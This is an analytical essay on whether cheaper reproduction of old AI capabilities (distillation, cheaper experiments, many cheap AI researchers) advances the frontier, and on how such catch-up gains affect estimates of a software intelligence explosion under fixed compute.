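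Epoch AI calculates that 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can supply about 10^23 FLOP in two months. With that figure, we can estimate when smaller groups could train an equally capable model:

| Chips available for two months | Training compute | Wait if needs fall 3× a year | Wait if needs fall 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 1,000 | 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 years | 1.5 years |
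| 100 | 10^23 FLOP | 6.3 years | 2.3 years |

Customers can often rent hundreds or even thousands of chips from cloud companies for weeks or months. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 20× a year, a very large number of groups could produce a capability two or three years after the halt that one company could produce when the halt began.

The 20× rate might not last that long, because no stronger teacher models would appear while the frontier stood still. If everyone's research compute were frozen, the followers' own discoveries would also slow.

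Some followers would not need to train anything, because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. *The Closing Window* notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a company publishes its model's weights or someone steals them, other groups can use the model immediately. Open-weight models are already close behind closed ones in some dangerous skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model at cyber tasks matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

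A government that caps training compute would therefore have to deal with the spread of whatever its developers had built before the cap. *The Closing Window* proposes restricting research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and argues that governments would probably need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. It considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make a published method secret again.

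The 2.3 years in the bottom row of this table is the same figure that the mistaken projection gave for a thousandfold rise in the leader's effective compute. At a catch-up rate of 20×, the number of chips needed to train a model as good as today's best falls a thousandfold in that time, but the best model itself might be no better than today's.

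## Can cheaper old capabilities push the frontier?

Catch-up gains could help the leader advance the frontier. A leader that can rebuild its best model with a tenth of the compute could use the other nine tenths for more reinforcement learning, more experiments, or running AI models that do research. A catch-up gain becomes a frontier gain if it lets the leader build a better model than it could have built with the same total compute without that gain. The case for leaving catch-up gains out of a frontier forecast rests on the assumption that they don't help the leader in this way.

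### Distil, train further, distil again

Suppose a developer distils its best model into one that needs less compute for each attempt at a task. The developer can then do more reinforcement learning on the new model with the same budget. If the result is better than the original model, the developer uses it as the next teacher and repeats the process.

Whether one round helps depends on three numbers. Let k be the factor by which attempts become cheaper, d the points lost in distillation, and s the points that reinforcement learning adds for each tenfold increase in attempts. Compared with spending the same budget on the original model,

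net gain in points = s × log₁₀ k − d

With invented values of s = 5 and k = 4, the extra attempts add 3 points. The developer finishes 1 point ahead if distillation loses 2 points, but 1 point behind if it loses 4. The formula assumes that both models learn equally well from reinforcement learning, but Forethought cites several studies in which small models level off far below larger ones. A second round saves nothing more unless the model becomes cheaper again, and a student can't keep shrinking without falling behind its teacher.

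The documented loops mostly save training time instead of shrinking the model. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report by Zhipu AI, describes the clearest case. The company trained a model on agent tasks with reinforcement learning for a set number of steps or until progress levelled off. It then used that model's answers to train a better starting model and resumed reinforcement learning on harder tasks. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar loop for a model that handles images. A new answer replaces the old one in the training data only if it scores higher, and the next round uses only tasks that the model solves some of the time.

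Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilling them into a single student by having them grade its output token by token. Across 12 benchmarks, the student averaged 0.2 points below the best teacher for each benchmark, with individual results ranging from 4.1 points above to 6.3 below. Combining the specialists therefore lost little performance on average, but it added little beyond what they could already do. Xiaomi says the student could be trained further with reinforcement learning to produce stronger teachers, but these results cover only one round.

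Other developers use similar methods. DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Training for Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 also rewards the student for correct outcomes, which *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes as a way to keep any one teacher's ability from limiting the student.

Controlled experiments give a better idea of what distillation contributes. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prepared an 8-billion-parameter model in different ways and then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The teacher had 32 billion parameters. The scores are averages over eight text benchmarks.

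| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 51.9 |
| Training on the teacher's written solutions | 37.8 | 47.5 |
| Teacher grades every token of the student's own answers | 37.0 | 59.2 |

Token-by-token grading hardly improved the score at first, but it made later training much more productive, so most of the benefit didn't show in the distilled model's immediate score. On tasks with images, the final advantage over no preparation was only 1.3 points. The teacher was also four times larger than the student, so the experiment doesn't test whether a leading developer can improve on its own best model this way.

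Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, come closer to answering the objection, because they used a weak model to improve stronger ones. They took a model with 1.5 billion parameters and compared its probabilities before and after reinforcement learning:

reward for a token = log p_after(token) − log p_before(token)

The stronger model wrote text and received a positive reward for tokens that training had made the small model more likely to produce. It therefore learned from the change in the small model without copying the small model's weaknesses. On the AIME 2024 mathematics test, the small model scored 51.3% after its own training. This method raised one stronger model from 56.7% to 63.1% and another from 72.5% to 77.6%. Ordinary distillation from the same small model lowered the first stronger model's score to about 50%.

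The method also saved compute. Reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on the small model and about 320 hours on a model with 7 billion parameters. The transfer added only four hours on fewer chips, and the larger model performed better than it did after the same number of steps of direct training. If this worked at the leader's scale, small models that take less compute to train would directly help produce a better large one. But the largest model in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, and Feng and colleagues warn that the transfer can fail when the small model's improvement has little relevance to the text the larger model writes.

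Repeating such steps may be harder than doing one. *ReSAIL* (2026) proposes a remedy for the collapse that can occur when agents learn from their own outputs over several cycles. It is also unclear how long post-training can keep helping without a better base model. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose base models predicted text equally well, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models. About half the pace therefore didn't depend on better text prediction. Some of that half may have come from training on the outputs of closed models, which wouldn't help a developer already at the frontier. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

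Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o3 is good evidence that a company at the frontier can gain a lot from reinforcement learning on a similar base model, but it doesn't show whether savings from distillation paid for any of that training. The first route is therefore plausible, and parts of it work in small models, but the documented loops come from companies that were behind the leaders.

### Spending the saving on experiments

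A fixed research budget covers more experiments when each one takes less compute. This advances the frontier only if those experiments help researchers find methods that work at the leader's scale.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader uses 10^26 FLOP for its largest training run and 9×10^25 FLOP a year for experiments. If each experiment has to be 1% as large as the main run, it takes 10^24 FLOP, and the leader can run 90 a year. If methods then become three times more efficient, the experiments produce better models, but a run 1% as large as the main one still takes 10^24 FLOP, so the leader can still run only 90.

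Catch-up gains save compute when an experiment requires a certain capability rather than a certain model size. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model has to solve some tasks before training can reinforce its successes. If a model that is just capable enough used to take 10^24 FLOP and now takes a third of that, the same compute budget covers 270 experiments instead of 90. A catch-up gain at this modest capability level could therefore help the leader find a better way to train its largest model. The transfer from the 1.5-billion-parameter model gives some reason to think that such findings can carry over.

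But small experiments can mislead. Forethought mentions research claiming that data filtering helps at low compute but becomes harmful at high compute. Small experiments can also understate a method's benefit, as with mixture-of-experts models. One study estimated that these models save a factor of 7 in compute at 10^22 FLOP, and another estimated a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. Each found that the advantage grows with compute. A laboratory that tested only small models could therefore adopt filtering that its largest model doesn't need and reject a network design that would have helped that model.

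No published study measures how many more frontier-advancing methods a leader finds when its experiments become cheaper. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomising compute budgets, which would help measure this. Until someone runs such a study, it would be a mistake to assume that making training three times cheaper makes research three times faster.

### Letting cheaper models do the research

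If a model takes a tenth as much compute to run, the same chips can run ten times as many copies of it to do research. This can advance the frontier if the model is good enough to do useful research and if more research labour leads to better methods without many more experiments. The leading developer can then make progress with an old capability, once it takes little enough compute to use on a large scale.

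If AI could do all the research, the process might feed on itself. Better methods would provide more or better AI researchers, who would find still better methods, all on the same chips. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, test for it with a number called r, the return on research. Doubling the total research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. In the simplest case, where progress depends only on AI labour, each doubling of efficiency takes

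2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and progress runs away. With r = 0.8, each takes 19% more time, and progress slows. Eth and Davidson name two things that could block an explosion even when r is high, the compute needed for experiments and the time needed to train new models.

Forecasters often estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, both on a logarithmic scale. The result depends heavily on whether the efficiency figure includes catch-up gains. Suppose research inputs grow 4× a year. An efficiency gain of 3× a year gives an r of log 3 / log 4, or 0.79, while 10× gives 1.66. If the true frontier rate is 3× and the rest of the 10× comes from followers copying stronger models, a forecaster who uses 10× will predict an explosion even though the leader's own research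 would slow down.

Anson Ho argues in an Epoch AI essay that earlier estimates of r assumed efficiency gains of 3× a year when the figure should be about 10×, and that correcting this would raise r several-fold. By the formula above, the correction would only roughly double r. Ho's 10× is also mainly a catch-up figure, so even a doubling may overstate r at the frontier.

Published views of the loop's strength differ widely. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put a 60% chance on a software intelligence explosion compressing more than three years of recent AI progress into one year. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, though he admits that forecasters have often underestimated AI. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*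 (2026), he also doubts that running many agents in parallel will greatly increase what AI can do. If he is right, cheap copies would be less useful.

Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone. If so, the third route could begin without further progress in pretraining. METR found that AI's help explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that this route has already begun, although Anthropic's compute was not fixed.

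### Davidson and Ho on scale-dependent methods

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent methods inflate estimates of r, which come from years when training runs were growing, whereas an explosion would have to happen with roughly constant compute. But he argues that the error is small if companies compare new methods with recent ones. He imagines a company that trains its 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model with 3×10^25. The usual comparison measures the new methods at the larger size, but Davidson would measure them at the old one:

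| | New methods at 2026 compute | New methods at 2025 compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used (FLOP) | 3×10^25 | 10^25 |
| Compute the 2025 methods need for the same score | 10^26 | 2.5×10^25 |
| Efficiency gain | 3.3× | 2.5× |

The right-hand column shows the frontier gain in the strict sense, with the leader's budget held fixed. On a logarithmic scale it is about a quarter smaller, so an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.91. Even this fairly small correction could turn a predicted explosion into a slowdown, because published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. But the numbers are made up, and Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their progress. If companies compare methods every few months, their training runs grow less between comparisons and the error shrinks further.

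Ho considers training compute a more serious bottleneck. Models of the explosion include research effort, and some include experiment compute, but as far as Ho knows, none includes larger training runs as a source of efficiency gains. If a few scale-dependent methods produced most past gains, these models attribute gains from larger runs to researchers. Ho leans towards thinking that the compute bottleneck will prevent a runaway, and puts the chance of efficiency improving by five orders of magnitude in a year at about 15%.

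The effect can be large over a long period. In Forethought's reading of the MIT experiments, if training runs stay at 10^18 FLOP, the total gain falls from 21,400× to 155×, which is about half as much progress on a logarithmic scale.

Davidson and Ho are partly talking about different estimates. Ho's objection is strong against the many estimates of r that rely on the 2024 regression, which covers 11 years. It is much weaker against the case Davidson has in mind, where a company compares its methods with its own from a few months earlier.

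The other half of Ho's concern is whether researchers would have found the new methods without larger training runs, and frequent measurement can't settle that. Forethought argues that such methods are easier to notice at larger scale, because their lead over a well-tuned older method widens. If so, even a correctly measured 2.5× would shrink after compute stopped growing. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises the same problem for AI researchers with small experiment budgets. However, Forethought also points out that training runs of 10^32 FLOP might reveal many methods that nobody can find at 10^27, so an intelligence explosion that began later could go further.

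### A loop that runs down

Suppose a leader with fixed compute completes one round of improvement every six months, by any of these routes, and the first round is worth a doubling of compute. In a steady loop, every later round is worth another doubling, while in a weakening loop, each adds half as many orders of magnitude as the one before.

| Round | Weakening loop, gain | Weakening loop, total | Steady loop, gain | Steady loop, total |
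|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| 2 | 1.41× | 2.8× | 2× | 4× |
| 3 | 1.19× | 3.4× | 2× | 8× |
| 4 | 1.09× | 3.7× | 2× | 16× |

The weakening loop never gets past 4×, however many rounds the leader completes. The steady loop sustains itself, but it isn't an explosion because each doubling takes six months. According to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an explosion requires the time per round to shrink towards zero. If each round took half as long as the last, the steady loop could in theory fit an unlimited number of rounds into one year, but training a model always takes some time.

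After the first round, nobody could tell the two loops apart. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a capability index, the loops' scores differ by 1.5 points after the second round and 6.4 after the fourth. Given the error ranges of public scores, outsiders might need two years to see the difference.

The company could find out sooner by measuring the frontier gain after each round. It would train models of several sizes with the new methods and with those of the previous round, and record how long the round took. It would have to keep its total compute for training and experiments constant. It would also have to count the compute used for any teacher model toward the method that relies on it, so that copying an old model with less compute doesn't count as progress. If the gain per month, in orders of magnitude, keeps falling over several rounds, the loop is weakening.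 If it holds steady, the loop is sustaining itself, and if it keeps rising, progress is accelerating without more compute.
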